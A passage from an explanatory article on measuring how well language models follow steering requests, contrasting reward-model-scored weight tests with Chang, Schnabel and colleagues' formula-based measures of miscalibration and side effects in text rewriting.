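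He and colleagues measured the results with reward models, not human judges. Their sample answers show why that matters. When they asked which superpower the model would not want, with all the weight on helpfulness, it listed some common superpowers, wished the user a fun day and said goodbye. With equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, it replied with a different question. Neither answer is helpful, though a few examples can't show how often this happens. A tester can check the reward model by scoring the answers with a second one that wasn't used in training, and by asking people to compare answers without telling them the weights.

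### Miscalibration and side effects

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked language models to rewrite texts and used fixed formulas instead of learned scorers to measure four qualities: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each quality runs from 0 to 1, so a text is a point in a four-dimensional space and a request is a movement from one point to another.

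Let z₀ be the original text, z* the requested point and ẑ the result. The steering error is the distance between ẑ and z*. Chang and colleagues split it into two parts:

miscalibration = error along the requested direction / distance requested

side effects = movement at right angles to the requested direction / distance moved

Suppose a text starts at 0.3 for both difficulty and formality, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.7 with no change in formality. The model produces 0.5 for difficulty and 0.6 for formality. It made half the requested change, so the miscalibration is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. It moved the text a distance of 0.36, and the unrequested change in formality was 0.3, so the side effects are 0.3 / 0.36 = 0.83. A model that did this every time could still have a perfect rank correlation between requested and achieved difficulty.

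The main test had 2,048 requests, each asking to change three of the four qualities. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, had a median steering error of 0.45, compared with 0.77 for random results. Its median for side effects was 0.72, which corresponds to moving about 46 degrees away from the requested direction. Larger models were better calibrated, but their side effects were hardly smaller. The median miscalibration of Llama 3.1 was 0.67 with 8 billion parameters and 0.46 with 70 billion. Some miscalibration was inevitable because the prompts used words such as "slightly" and "much" instead of numbers. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

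Many side effects came from qualities that usually go together. When Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 for a harder text without mentioning formality, the text usually became more formal too. The median steering error was 0.40 when a request moved difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.54 when it moved them in opposite directions. The two can change separately, because the difficulty formula uses the length of words and sentences and the formality formula uses the parts of speech. A tester who requests only common combinations, such as harder and more formal, will overestimate the user's control.

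More detailed prompts did little to reduce side effects. The researchers then trained the smaller Llama 3.1 with reinforcement learning on requests to change either difficulty or formality without changing the other. The table shows mean results on new texts.

| Version | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 attempts, before training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
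| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

The untrained model's side effects were low partly because it copied the original text unchanged in 13 per cent of cases, which produces no side effects. The problem shows up in its miscalibration, which was nearly 1. Training on only one part of the error made the other part worse, while training on the whole error gave much better calibration with slightly more side effects.

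Chang and colleagues also report that training almost closed the gap in side effects between requests that moved the two qualities in the same direction and requests that moved them in opposite directions. They take this as a sign of more independent control. But the gap closed mainly because side effects on the same-direction requests rose from 0.216 to 0.322. Side effects on the opposite-direction requests barely improved, falling from 0.330 to 0.317.

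These findings are compatible with He and colleagues' favourable results, because the two studies measured different things. He and colleagues trained models specifically to follow numerical weights and checked the order of the results. That check does not measure the size of each change or what happened to qualities without a weight. For example, the model that trades humour against helpfulness could become more harmful as the humour weight rises, and their two-quality tests would not detect it.

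A tester can look for such side effects by scoring harmlessness, length and other unweighted qualities throughout the sweep.
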